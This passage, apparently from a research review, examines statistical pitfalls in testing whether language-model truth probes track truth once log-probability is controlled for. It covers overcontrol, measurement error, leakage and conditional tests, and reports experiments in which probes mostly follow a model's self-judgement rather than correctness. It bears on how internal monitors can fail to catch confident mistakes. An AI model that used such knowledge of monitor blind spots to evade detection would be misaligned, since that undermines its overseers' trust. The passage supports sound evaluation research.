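All three scores look perfect before adjustment. After residualizing, even a score identical to the truth label has an AUROC of only .68, which most researchers would call weak. No score can have a semipartial correlation with truth above .31 on these statements, because log-probability explains 90% of the variance in truth and the squared correlation can't exceed the remaining 10%.

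The partial correlation doesn't have this ceiling, but it depends entirely on that remaining 10%, so a little noise in the score affects it much more. The second score correlates with truth at .95 before adjustment and .69 after. On data like these, a residualized AUROC of .62 would be weak evidence against a truth probe, and a researcher who reported only that number would mislead most readers.

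### Wide intervals and wrong signs

The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor. Suppose a researcher predicts the score from truth and log-probability together. If $R^2$ is the share of the variance in truth that log-probability explains, the factor for the coefficient on truth is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-R^2} = \frac{1}{1-.95^2} \approx 10.3$$

The variance of the estimated coefficient is about ten times what it would be if truth and log-probability were uncorrelated and everything else stayed the same. The confidence interval is therefore about 3.2 times as wide, the square root of ten. Both factors are the same for every probe tested on these statements, because they depend only on truth and log-probability.

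A weak but real truth probe might have a score that correlates with truth at .50 and is otherwise noise. With 50 statements, the 95% interval for its coefficient on truth would typically run from about −.3 to 1.3, and about one sample in ten would give a negative coefficient. If truth and log-probability were uncorrelated, the interval would run from about .25 to .75. A sample that makes the coefficient on truth too low will also usually make the one on log-probability too high, so a truth probe can look like a likelihood probe by chance.

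Many textbooks treat a variance inflation factor of 10 as a sign of a serious problem. O'Brien (2007) argues in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* that values of 10, 20 or even 40 do not by themselves discredit a regression, because other things also affect a coefficient's variance. For example, the "truth plus noise" score in the table contains so little noise that, with about 350 statements, its coefficient of .95 would have an interval of only about .85 to 1.05. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) points out that a low factor does not rule out false positives caused by correlated predictors.

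Dropping log-probability from the regression would narrow the interval, but the coefficient on truth would then include the effect of likelihood on the score. Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, warns that common remedies avoid the apparent problem only by biasing the estimates. Schisterman, Perkins and colleagues (2017), in *Collinearity and Causal Diagrams*, recommend choosing controls by causal structure, however strongly the variables are correlated. Their estimates of total effects stayed unbiased even when two variables were almost perfectly correlated, as long as the model was properly specified.

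### Likely falsehoods and unlikely truths

Four times as many statements would halve the estimate's interval. But if nearly all the true statements are likely and nearly all the false ones are unlikely, more statements of the same kind mostly add to the same two clusters. The regression then relies on an assumption about how the score behaves between them.

That assumption can decide the result. A probe could track only likelihood, but give one high score to every statement above some log-probability and one low score to every statement below it. With the threshold halfway between the true and false groups, its scores would match the truth labels on about 99.9% of the translation statements. A straight line can't fit the jump in scores, so the score's partial correlation with truth would be about .98 even after adjusting for log-probability. Using a million statements would narrow the confidence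 interval without correcting the error.

Before adjusting, a researcher should therefore plot the log-probabilities of the true and false statements on one axis and count the exceptions, which are false statements likelier than the median true one and true statements less likely than the median false one. If log-probabilities are normally distributed within each group, about 7% of each group would be exceptions in the earlier worked example, where truth and log-probability correlate at .60. The share would be about 1 in 1,600 for the city statements and less than one in a billion for the translations.

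Reading the exceptions also helps, because when there are only a few, the adjusted estimate depends heavily on them, and some may be ambiguous or mislabelled. If there are none, it is better to report that the data cannot separate truth from log-probability than to report an adjusted number.

Pooling the translations with their negations would replace one confound with another. The opposite correlations in the two sets can cancel and bring the variance inflation factor close to 1, but nearly all the likely falsehoods would contain "not" and almost none of the likely truths would. Comparing equally likely true and false statements would therefore mean comparing affirmative statements with negated ones.

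Lu's attempt to match answers on length shows how poor overlap can shrink a sample and make estimates less precise. He compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics questions, the two groups differed in length by 1.2 standard deviations, and matching kept only 468 of 1,273 answers, partly because one group was much larger than the other. For OLMo-3-7B, it kept 154 of 325. The interval for his main contrast, a difference between two AUROCs, widened from .236–.419 to .065–.329 but stayed above zero.

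### When removing log-probability raises performance

An earlier example showed that removing log-probability can make a probe look better, which statisticians call suppression. This also happens when the score rises with log-probability but true statements have lower log-probability than false ones, so the effects of truth and log-probability on the score partly cancel.

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of truth and log-probability, each measured in standard deviations, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows this probe on statements with the correlations between truth and log-probability that Marks and Tegmark measured.

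| Statements | Correlation of truth with log-probability | Raw AUROC | Residualized AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English translation | .95 | 1.00 | .59 |
| Spanish–English translation, negated | −.89 | .59 | .68 |

On the negated statements, the score correlates with both truth and log-probability at only .16. Truth and log-probability correlate with each other at −.89, so the numerator of the partial correlation is .16 − (.16 × −.89), or about .30, nearly double the raw correlation with truth. The same adjustment that reveals some of the probe's ability on this set removes most of its apparent ability on the other, although the score depends on truth in exactly the same way in both.

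Real scores can also rise after adjustment, as Lu's main contrast did in six of eight comparisons. But a rise doesn't prove that likelihood was masking a truth signal, because the measure of word rarity also became related to truth after adjustment. Keeping the subject fixed, as matched pairs do, would help separate the two explanations.

### If nothing remains

Researchers who measure incremental gain can reply that a probe that adds nothing to log-probability isn't worth using, however truth and log-probability are causally related. The reply is strong partly because anyone whose probe fails after adjustment can always blame overcontrol, claiming that the adjustment removed the truth signal.

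But a probe that adds little on one set of statements may be essential on another. Even a perfect truth probe would add almost nothing to log-probability on the affirmative translations. It would still work on the negated ones, whereas log-probability and any probe that followed plausibility would rank false statements above true ones. The practical reply is therefore convincing only if the test statements resemble those the probe will be used on, including any false statements with high log-probability.

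Other signals can add useful information to log-probability. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. The answer's log-probability predicted the model's yes-or-no response with an AUROC of .668, and adding the model's earlier stated confidence raised this to .832. Among wrong answers, log-probability was no better than guessing (.481) at predicting which errors the model would catch, while stated confidence reached .737. A linear probe on the newline after the answer reached .958 on the same task, compared with .715 for the best combination of signals that don't use hidden states.

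These gains are large, but they are for predicting the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is true. The probe had a smaller advantage in predicting whether a revised answer would be correct. Among wrong answers that the model went on to change, the probe predicted which new answers were correct with an AUROC of .614, compared with .475 for the combination of other signals.

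## Whether the adjustment removes all of plausibility

Even if a probe score still separates true from false statements after a researcher regresses out log-probability, those who would rather change the data can argue that the remaining separation may come from plausibility rather than truth. Log-probability is an imperfect measure of plausibility, and the regression may get the shape of its relation to the probe score wrong. This problem makes bad probes look good, an error in the opposite direction from overcontrol.

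### An imperfect measure leaves a false remainder

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use swimming pool deaths to illustrate the problem. These deaths tend to rise on days when people buy more ice cream. Hot weather explains both, so controlling for temperature should remove the correlation. In their simulation of 120 summer days, the correlation was .49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −.02. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, it fell only to .33. They had set the reliability of the ratings to .40, meaning that 40% of the variance came from the temperature and the rest was noise. A false correlation remained in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

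For a truth probe, plausibility takes the place of temperature and log-probability takes the place of the ratings. Suppose the score and truth each correlate with plausibility at .80 and are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate with each other at .80 × .80 = .64, which gives the probe an AUROC of .88 under the usual normality assumption. If log-probability measures plausibility with a reliability of .70, it correlates with plausibility at $\sqrt{.70}$, or .84, and with both the score and truth at .80 × .84, or .67. The partial correlation is

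$$\frac{.64 - .67 \times .67}{1 - .67^2} \approx .35$$

It should be zero, because the score has no connection with truth except through plausibility. The residualized AUROC is .65, which a researcher could easily report as a modest truth signal that survived the control. The size of the false remainder depends on the reliability:

| Reliability of log-probability | Partial correlation | Residualized AUROC |
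|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | .50 |
| .95 | .08 | .53 |
| .90 | .15 | .56 |
| .70 | .35 | .65 |
| .50 | .47 | .72 |

The false remainder is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample. At a reliability of .95, it would be significant about a third of the time with 350 statements and about 95% of the time with 2,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across conditions typical of different sciences. At a reliability of .80 and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the actual rate was 7% for small experiments with 30 people and strong correlations (.6), but 25% for surveys of 30,000 people with weak ones (.2). A tiny p-value for a residualized score therefore does little to rule out leftover plausibility.

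### What else log-probability contains

The noise in log-probability comes from everything other than plausibility that makes text more or less likely. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate some of these influences. In their framework, a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string of words $s$ is then a sum over the possible messages $m$, with $g$ equal to 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not:

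$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one if the grammatical sentence says something unusual. GPT-2, an early language model, gives a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom have reason to mention several moons.

When Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, no version of string probability separated the two groups with an AUROC above .75. Within pairs of sentences that had nearly the same message, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

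They were studying grammar, so the message was a nuisance variable. For truth probes, the probability of the message is the part of log-probability closest to plausibility, while grammar, length and word choice are noise. Even the probability of the message is not quite the same as plausibility. "Gaborone is in Botswana" is a rare message because few people write about Gaborone, but the claim would not surprise readers.

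Some versions of log-probability remove part of this noise. One that Hu and colleagues tested, the syntactic log-odds ratio, subtracts each token's overall log-probability, estimated from its frequency in a large body of text, and averages the result:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) - \log p(w_t)\right]$$

In the first example, "Gaborone" had a log-probability of −12.0 at the start of its sentence. If its overall frequency corresponds to a log-probability of −12.5, the word adds 0.5 to the sum instead of subtracting 12. The ratio and the mean log-probability per token separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the other three versions, which did not correct for length, but the two groups still overlapped a lot.

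The calculation that gave .35 also assumes the noise is unrelated to the probe score. If rare names lower both log-probability and the probe score, the false remainder could be larger or smaller than in the table, or negative.

### Curved relations

A regression can also miss plausibility because it has the wrong functional form. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. A variable $O$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a second variable is its square, $R = O^2$. The probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-O^2})$, which is .73 when $O$ is −1 or 1 and .50 when it is 0.

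To apply this to truth probes, let $O$ be log-probability (low, middling or high), let $R$ be the probe score, and let the label be truth. The score depends entirely on log-probability, so it contains no further information about truth. But a logistic regression on $O$ alone can do no better than predict 65% for every statement, because true statements are equally common at both extremes. Adding $R$ makes the predicted probabilities exactly right and lowers the log loss by 0.0257 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). This false gain would remain with unlimited data. Residualizing fails too. The slope of $R$ on $O$ is zero, so the regression subtracts nothing and the score's correlation with truth stays at .23.

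In real data, a linear regression can miss much of what a confounder explains. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether the attention scores between pairs of genes, in models trained on gene activity in single cells, identified genes known to regulate each other. Simple properties of the genes, such as their average activity, explained 3% of the variance in the attention scores in a linear regression. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and can follow almost any curve, explained 23%. The linear result alone would have suggested there was little to control for, but removing what these properties predicted lowered the AUROC from .66 to .54.

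The explained variance does not determine how far the AUROC will fall. In immune cells, the same kind of properties explained 27% of the variance in a different score with a linear regression and 51% with boosted trees, yet the AUROC fell only from .76 to .73. Immune cells are not language models, but the same should hold for truth probes, so researchers need to compute the residualized AUROC with a flexible regression rather than infer it from the explained variance.

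With only one confound, a spline (a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces) is usually flexible enough. The researcher should fit it in folds, as in the linear procedure. Otherwise, a very flexible curve can follow individual scores and remove some of the signal along with the confound.

A better curve can't make up for a lack of overlap in log-probability between true and false statements. On the Spanish–English translations, a flexible curve could rise sharply between the unlikely false statements and the likely true ones. It would then remove almost everything from the scores of the threshold probe described earlier, as it should, but also from those of a perfect truth probe.

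### Datasets with opposite slopes

Pooling datasets can hide a strong relation between probe score and log-probability, even when that relation is linear within each dataset. Suppose we pool equal numbers of affirmative and negated city statements, where truth correlates with log-probability at .85 in the affirmative set and −.63 in the negated set. Suppose also that a probe score correlates with log-probability at .70 in the affirmative set and −.70 in the negated set, and is related to truth only through log-probability. A probe might behave this way if it tracked how closely the city and the country are associated, but reversed its score whenever the sentence contained "not".

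The table assumes that score and log-probability have the same mean and spread in both sets.

| Statements | Score and log-probability | Truth and log-probability | Score and truth | Partial correlation of score and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | .70 | .85 | .60 | 0 |
| Negated | −.70 | −.63 | .44 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0 | .11 | .52 | .52 |

The two slopes cancel, so a regression on the pooled statements removes nothing from either set. The residualized AUROC is about .80, even though the score in each set is related to truth only through log-probability. An indicator variable for each dataset wouldn't help, because it adjusts only the averages, which are already equal. The regression needs a separate slope for each dataset $d$ as well:

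$$s_i = a_d + b_d L_i + e_i$$

A pooled slope can be wrong for each dataset even when the datasets' slopes have the same sign. If the slope is .9 in one dataset and .1 in another, a pooled slope of .5 removes too little from the first and too much from the second.

This hypothetical probe, which reverses an association after "not", would come close to computing truth on most statements about cities. But it would still label a popular misconception true and its negation false, so a researcher would want to know that it relies on association.

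### Probes that work mainly on likely text

Log-probability can affect how well a probe works as well as the average level of its scores. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports an experiment with ten models and over 2,000 probes. The researchers altered true and false statements by adding typos or punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered dataset, so the results reflect more than old probes failing on new text.

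For Llama 3.1 8B, linear and nonlinear probes both had AUROCs of at least .96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, but got worse as average perplexity rose. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as on those simple statements. Among the models compared, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, had the steepest decline, and Gemma-3 4B had almost none.

Perplexity was not the only cause, since translation made the probes perform worse without measurably raising perplexity. Typos may also make it harder for the model to recognize the fact. The experiment compared whole datasets by their average perplexity, so it doesn't show that a probe does worse on the less likely statements within one dataset.

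If it does, subtracting the average effect of log-probability won't change that. Take a true and a false statement with the same log-probability $L$, and let $f(L)$ be the fitted line or curve. Then

$$\big(s_{\text{true}} - f(L)\big) - \big(s_{\text{false}} - f(L)\big) = s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{false}}$$

The regression subtracts the same number from the scores of a true and a false statement with the same log-probability, so the gap between them does not change. Suppose half of the statements are likely, with true ones scoring two standard deviations above false ones, and the other half are unlikely, with no gap. The AUROC is .92 in the first half and .50 in the second, both before and after the adjustment. The residualized AUROC over all the statements is .74, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

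Such a probe separates true statements from equally likely false ones in the first half, so it isn't simply measuring plausibility. But its overall AUROC would be a poor guide to how it handles unusual text. Reporting the AUROC in several bands of log-probability would show the difference.

### Leakage after the adjustment

A flexible classifier can cause a different problem when it is trained on features from which the confound has already been removed. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) used linear regression to remove confounds from each feature, then trained decision trees, neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers. As an extreme test, they used the label itself as the confound, so the adjustment should have made the label harder to predict. On data about bank customers, a small decision tree's AUROC instead rose from .75 to .98. When they shuffled every feature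 before the adjustment, which destroyed its relation to the label, the AUROC still rose from .48 to .99.

For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages .52 for true statements and .48 for false ones. Regressing out the label subtracts each group's average, so the feature becomes −.52 or .48 for true statements and −.48 or .52 for false ones. These values differ between the groups by only .04, but a decision tree can now recover every label from them. Linear classifiers can't easily exploit such small differences, and logistic regression got worse after the adjustment, as it should.

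Milder confounds can leak too. The 2022 preprint of *Confound-leakage* gives an example with 126 people and 6,016 measurements of their speech. A classifier for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had an AUROC of .71, which rose to .86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and depression, and to .91 when they regressed out only depression. The AUROC was still .84 with shuffled speech measurements, so the classifier was probably detecting depression scores that the adjustment had put into the features.

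Leakage, like the bias that Snoek and colleagues found, affects only classifiers trained on the residuals. It is therefore a risk when training a neural network on residualized activations, but not when residualizing a fixed probe's score. Activations are less prone to leakage than features with only a few possible values, but Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage with skewed continuous features, and the risk grew with the number of features.

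A researcher can check for leakage by shuffling each activation dimension, residualizing and retraining the probe. An AUROC clearly above .5 would suggest leakage, but one near .5 doesn't rule it out. In one simulation, leakage raised the share of variance explained from .29 to .42, yet shuffled features gave about zero, and only shuffling within each value of the confound revealed the leakage.

A rise after adjustment can also have a harmless cause. In a second cell type, removing gene properties with boosted trees raised the AUROC of one of Kendiukhov's scores from .656 to .692. He trained no classifier on the residuals and attributes the rise to suppression.

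### False gains from training

A similar problem affects incremental gains. Liang and colleagues tested how often a probe appears to add information when there is none to add. They asked whether internal routing signals in vision transformers, which classify images, help predict whether a classification is correct. These signals record how a model directs its computation for each image. The baseline was the model's confidence in its answer.

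To create a case where routing could add no information about correctness beyond confidence, they kept the real confidence and routing values but replaced the correctness labels. They fitted a logistic function of confidence on half of the images and used it to draw random labels for the other half. A small neural network still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe never did.

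The cause was a default in the training software, which kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, although the comparison between networks used log loss. Accuracy depends only on whether a predicted probability is above or below one half, so a network can reach its best accuracy long before its probabilities are good. A curved relation can't be the cause, because the baseline could represent the logistic function that produced the labels.

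They confirmed this by training every network for 100 passes through the data and choosing a version afterward. Choosing by accuracy gave false gains in 50 of 120 evaluations, and choosing by log loss gave none. On average, the baseline version chosen by accuracy came after 18 passes, and the one chosen by log loss came after 56. Replacing the routing signals with random noise produced the same pattern, with 80 false gains out of 120 when choosing by accuracy and none when choosing by log loss.

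Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, give an equation that makes both kinds of error easier to understand. If $T$ is correctness, $c$ confidence and $R$ routing, then

$$\text{observed gain} = I(T; R \mid c) + e_c - e_{c,R}$$

Here $I(T; R \mid c)$ is the information that routing really adds, and $e_c$ and $e_{c,R}$ are the amounts by which the baseline and the combined model fall short of the best possible predictions from their inputs. A poorly trained baseline has a large $e_c$, which looks like a gain from routing. In the null test it was about 0.026 nats when the software chose by accuracy, and under 0.001 when it chose by log loss.

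The last term can hide a real gain, because extra inputs usually make a model harder to fit. After the researchers fixed the choice of version, the comparison no longer gave false gains, but it also failed to detect an implanted signal of about 0.005 nats in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. In the companion audit, networks recovered between 24% and 59% of an implanted signal twice as large.

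All of these experiments used vision models, so language models may behave differently. When log-probability is the only baseline input, AUROC should be less sensitive than log loss to stopping the baseline's training too early. The baseline's probabilities may then be too close together, but they will usually still rank the statements in the same order. Adding a single probe score in a logistic regression is safer still, because it needs no choice of training checkpoint.

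### Better measures of plausibility

Flexible regressions don't help with noise in log-probability. To correct for that noise, the researcher needs more measures of plausibility or an estimate of how noisy her current one is.

Averaging several equally reliable measures helps if their errors are independent. If each has a reliability of .70, the average of two has a reliability of .82 and the average of four has .90. In the earlier example, the false partial correlation would fall from .35 to .24 with two measures and to .15 with four. But the sum, mean and minimum of one model's token log-probabilities all use the same numbers, so their errors are far from independent. Log-probabilities from other models should help more, although a name like Gaborone will be rare for all of them.

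An errors-in-variables model instead corrects for the noise. If $\lambda$ is the reliability of log-probability, the corrected partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{st} - r_{sL}\,r_{tL}/\lambda}{\sqrt{1 - r_{sL}^2/\lambda}\,\sqrt{1 - r_{tL}^2/\lambda}}$$

With the right reliability of .70, this correction gives zero in the example, as it should. But $\lambda$ is hard to estimate. A researcher might use the correlation between two models' log-probabilities. If they correlate at .90 because both are low for the same rare names, she will overestimate the reliability, and the corrected value will still be .28.

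Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the noise into the regression and keep the false-positive rate correct if their assumptions hold. When the reliability is unknown, researchers can use the same models to find out how low it would have to be to explain away a result. For a single measure, the remainder disappears when

$$\lambda = \frac{r_{sL}\,r_{tL}}{r_{st}}$$

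For the probe in the first worked example, whose score correlated with truth at .80, this value is .70 × .60 / .80, or about .53. Almost half of the variance in log-probability would have to be noise before plausibility alone could account for that correlation. For the probe with the false remainder of .35, the value is .70, which is easier to believe. The value is quick to compute and would be useful to report next to any partial correlation.

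### Testing at a fixed log-probability

Some researchers test for added information by shuffling the probe scores among all the statements and checking whether the real scores do better. This is a poor control for log-probability, because shuffling breaks the score's relation to log-probability as well as to truth. In the companion audit, for example, a network given the real routing signals predicted correctness better across 24 trained models than one given shuffled signals, but worse than one that used confidence alone.

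A conditional permutation test, which Berrett and colleagues published in 2020, shuffles more carefully:

1. Estimate how the scores are distributed at each level of log-probability.
2. Reassign the scores among the statements, favouring assignments that fit this distribution. The new scores then have about the same relation to log-probability as the real ones, but no further relation to truth.
3. Compute the gain over the baseline with the reassigned scores, retraining any model from scratch.
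4. Repeat many times and count how often the reassigned scores do at least as well as the real ones.

Liang and colleagues used 79 reassignments. In the two settings where the ordinary comparison had missed the implanted signal every time, this test detected it in 11 of 20 attempts in one and 10 of 20 in the other. It gave one false alarm in 40 attempts without a signal, and 59 in the 3,840 evaluations of their wider null test.

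The test is exact only if the distribution in step 1 is correct. With the real correctness labels, it gave repeated positive results in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output measure. When the researchers tried two other ways of estimating the distribution, four of the 12 no longer met their criterion.

This dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests of whether two variables are unrelated once a third, continuous variable is held fixed. If such a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every possible form of the null hypothesis, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real relation, however large the sample.

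The proof applies to truth probes because it requires only that the third variable, here log-probability, be continuous. Few statements share exactly the same log-probability, so a researcher has to compare statements whose log-probabilities are only close. Any relation she then finds between score and truth could come from a sufficiently jagged dependence on log-probability. Sorting statements into a few bands of log-probability allows an exact test, but only of whether score and truth are related within a band, where log-probability still varies.

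The researcher therefore needs an assumption, such as that the score changes smoothly with log-probability. Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, whose assumption is fairly easy to judge. The researcher predicts both the score and truth from log-probability, using any suitable regression for each, and multiplies the two residuals for each statement. She then divides the average product by its standard error. For large samples, the test is valid if both regressions are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than one over the number of statements. The test is much like a partial correlation with curves in place of straight lines. In the example where the score is the square of log-probability, a good curve leaves no residual in the score, so the false gain disappears.

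The measure can miss relations that cancel out, such as a score that is higher for true statements than for false ones when the statements are likely, but lower when they are unlikely. Testing the residuals for any kind of dependence would catch these but can give false positives. In an example from Shah and Peters, two variables are unrelated at any fixed value of a third, but both vary more when the third is far from zero. Their residuals are therefore large at the same values of the third variable, and a general test of dependence would wrongly reject conditional independence.

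Even a perfect test would hold only log-probability fixed. In the example with the partial correlation of .35, the test would correctly detect a relation between score and truth, but a researcher would be wrong to call that relation a truth signal.

Reversed data can help show whether the adjustment has removed all of plausibility, even when nobody knows how noisy log-probability is. Suppose the false statements are more plausible, so truth correlates with plausibility at −.80 instead of .80. After the same adjustment, the same probe would have a partial correlation with truth of −.35, whereas a probe that tracked truth would still score the true statements higher.

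## What survives in experiments, and whether it is truth

A probe's signal can survive the removal of log-probability and still not track truth. The clearest evidence comes from Lu, who regressed log-probability out of his probe scores and also tested what the scores track when a model is wrong about its own answer.

### Right answers rejected, wrong answers endorsed

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model, separately for each, whether it believed the answer was correct. He kept the pair only if, for both answers, the model put at least 70% of the probability on either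 "Yes" or "No".

Each answer therefore has two labels, its correctness and the model's self-judgement. The two usually agree, so a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could be picking up either. Lu calls the exceptions conflict cases. In his example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then says this is correct. In the opposite conflict, the model rejects a right answer. A truth probe should score the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe that follows self-judgement should do the reverse.

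Lu recorded the activation at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the question about whether it was correct. He then computed two directions from the average activations of the four kinds of answer. In the formulas, R and W stand for right and wrong answers, and Y and N for the model's later "Yes" or "No":

$$\theta_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{RY} - \mu_{WY}) + (\mu_{RN} - \mu_{WN})\right]$$

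$$\theta_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{RY} - \mu_{RN}) + (\mu_{WY} - \mu_{WN})\right]$$

The correctness direction compares right and wrong answers that received the same self-judgement. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed and rejected answers that are equally correct. Their sum is $\mu_{RY} - \mu_{WN}$, the contrast a researcher would get using only answers on which the two labels agree.

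Lu fitted both directions on one set of questions and tested them on the conflict cases from the other set. He averaged the AUROCs from every layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth, which avoids choosing a layer that happens to give a good result.

### What the contrast measures

Lu's main measure is a contrast between two AUROCs, both computed on the conflict cases:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\theta_{\text{self}} \to \text{self-judgement}) - \text{AUROC}(\theta_{\text{correct}} \to \text{correctness})$$

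On conflict cases the two labels are always opposite, so a direction with an AUROC of .30 for correctness has an AUROC of .70 for self-judgement. The contrast is therefore twice the amount by which the two directions' average AUROC for self-judgement exceeds .5. A contrast of .45 means that this average is .725, not that a probe is 45% accurate. It doesn't show that the directions differ, because two identical directions with an AUROC of .725 for self-judgement would also give .45.

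The table shows the results before and after Lu's adjustment.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, AUROC for self-judgement | Correctness direction, AUROC for correctness | Raw contrast | Adjusted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | .750 | .300 | .450 | .470 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | .670 | .368 | .302 | .339 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | .823 | .222 | .601 | .624 |
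| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | .572 | .434 | .138 | .280 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | .708 | .286 | .422 | .431 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | .781 | .215 | .566 | .619 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | .928 | .167 | .761 | .751 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | .776 | .441 | .334 | .180 |

After Lu regressed out the response's mean log-probability per token and its number of tokens, all eight contrasts stayed positive, from .180 to .751, and their intervals all excluded zero. On average, then, the two directions still followed self-judgement.

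The largest changes went in opposite directions. When the probe was fitted on films and tested on mathematics, the contrast for Llama rose from .138 to .280, an example of the suppression described earlier. Its average AUROC for self-judgement rose from .57 to .64. On the same test, the contrast for OLMo fell from .334 to .180, and its average AUROC fell from .67 to .59.

Length may explain much of both changes. In these two comparisons, the rejected right answers and the endorsed wrong ones differed in length by more than a standard deviation. With length matched as described earlier and no control for log-probability, the contrast was .415 for Llama and .198 for OLMo. Likelihood could have contributed to the change for OLMo, since log-probability alone predicted self-judgement on these cases with an AUROC of .768. For Llama the AUROC was only .513, close to chance, so likelihood could have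 masked little of the contrast. All eight contrasts stayed positive after matching, and OLMo's was the lowest.

The film results are a more convincing test of likelihood than the mathematics results. A response to a film question contains only an actor's name, so its mean log-probability is close to a measure of the answer alone. A response to a mathematics problem also contains the reasoning, up to a limit of 384 tokens, so its average could hide how surprising the answer itself was. The four adjusted contrasts on films range from .431 to .751.

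### The survivor follows self-judgement

Lu built the correctness direction to separate right answers from wrong ones, but on conflict cases it tended to score endorsed mistakes above rejected right answers. Its AUROC was below chance in all eight comparisons, ranging from .167 to .441, and seven of the eight intervals excluded .5.

Lu got the same result with a truth probe built the usual way, from the difference in means between all the right and all the wrong answers, without using the self-judgement labels. Marks and Tegmark did the same with their statements. Lu's direction ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from .567 to .874. A researcher with such a probe could remove log-probability from its scores, find a strong signal left over, and wrongly call it truth.

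The correctness direction usually failed even without transfer between mathematics and films. When Lu fitted it on some questions from a set and tested it on others from the same set, it beat chance only for Llama on mathematics, with an AUROC of .693. The other seven AUROCs ranged from .219 to .483.

Lu then applied the directions to MMLU and to a two-answer version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. He inserted the letter of each answer option instead of letting the model write one. The self-judgement direction scored above chance on self-judgement in all 16 cases (AUROC .544 to .823), while the correctness direction scored below chance on correctness in all 16 (.206 to .487). After he adjusted for the letter's log-probability, the token count and which letter it was, 15 of the 16 contrasts had intervals above zero. The exception was −.030, for OLMo's film directions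 on TruthfulQA.

The correctness direction may still contain some information about truth. In another analysis, Lu used all four kinds of answer and gave each question its own intercept, to compare answers to the same question. Scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness at a given self-judgement (standardized coefficients of .10 to .23), but they rose two to four times as much with self-judgement (.35 to .69). The probe therefore looks like a truth probe when the two labels agree, because both effects push the score the same way, but its score mostly follows self-judgement when they conflict.

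Lu built the correctness direction by comparing answers with the same self-judgement, yet the direction still follows self-judgement. One possible reason is that "Yes" and "No" are coarse labels. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of .99 for its right answers and .80 for its wrong ones. Both groups would be labelled "Yes", so the difference between them would still include the difference in probability. Controlling for plausibility with an imperfect measure would have the same problem. Repeating the analysis with the probabilities in place of the labels would test this explanation.

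Self-judgement is therefore a confound that remains after log-probability is removed, like the compliance with instructions that von Klinski and colleagues found. Lu notes that self-judgement could itself reflect evidence about the answer, familiarity, fluency or a general policy about how to respond. A simple tendency to say yes is an unlikely explanation, because all 16 contrasts on MMLU and TruthfulQA remained positive when the model was asked to reply with "X" or "Y" instead of "Yes" or "No", with the meanings of the letters swapped half the time.

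### How far Lu's result extends

Lu used only questions that produced both right and wrong answers, and only where the model judged both of the chosen answers confidently. For OLMo, 362 of the 5,549 mathematics problems met these conditions. The results therefore don't measure how often conflict cases would arise in ordinary use. If they are rare, a probe that follows self-judgement could still predict correctness quite well overall while failing on the confident mistakes that are most important for a monitor to catch.

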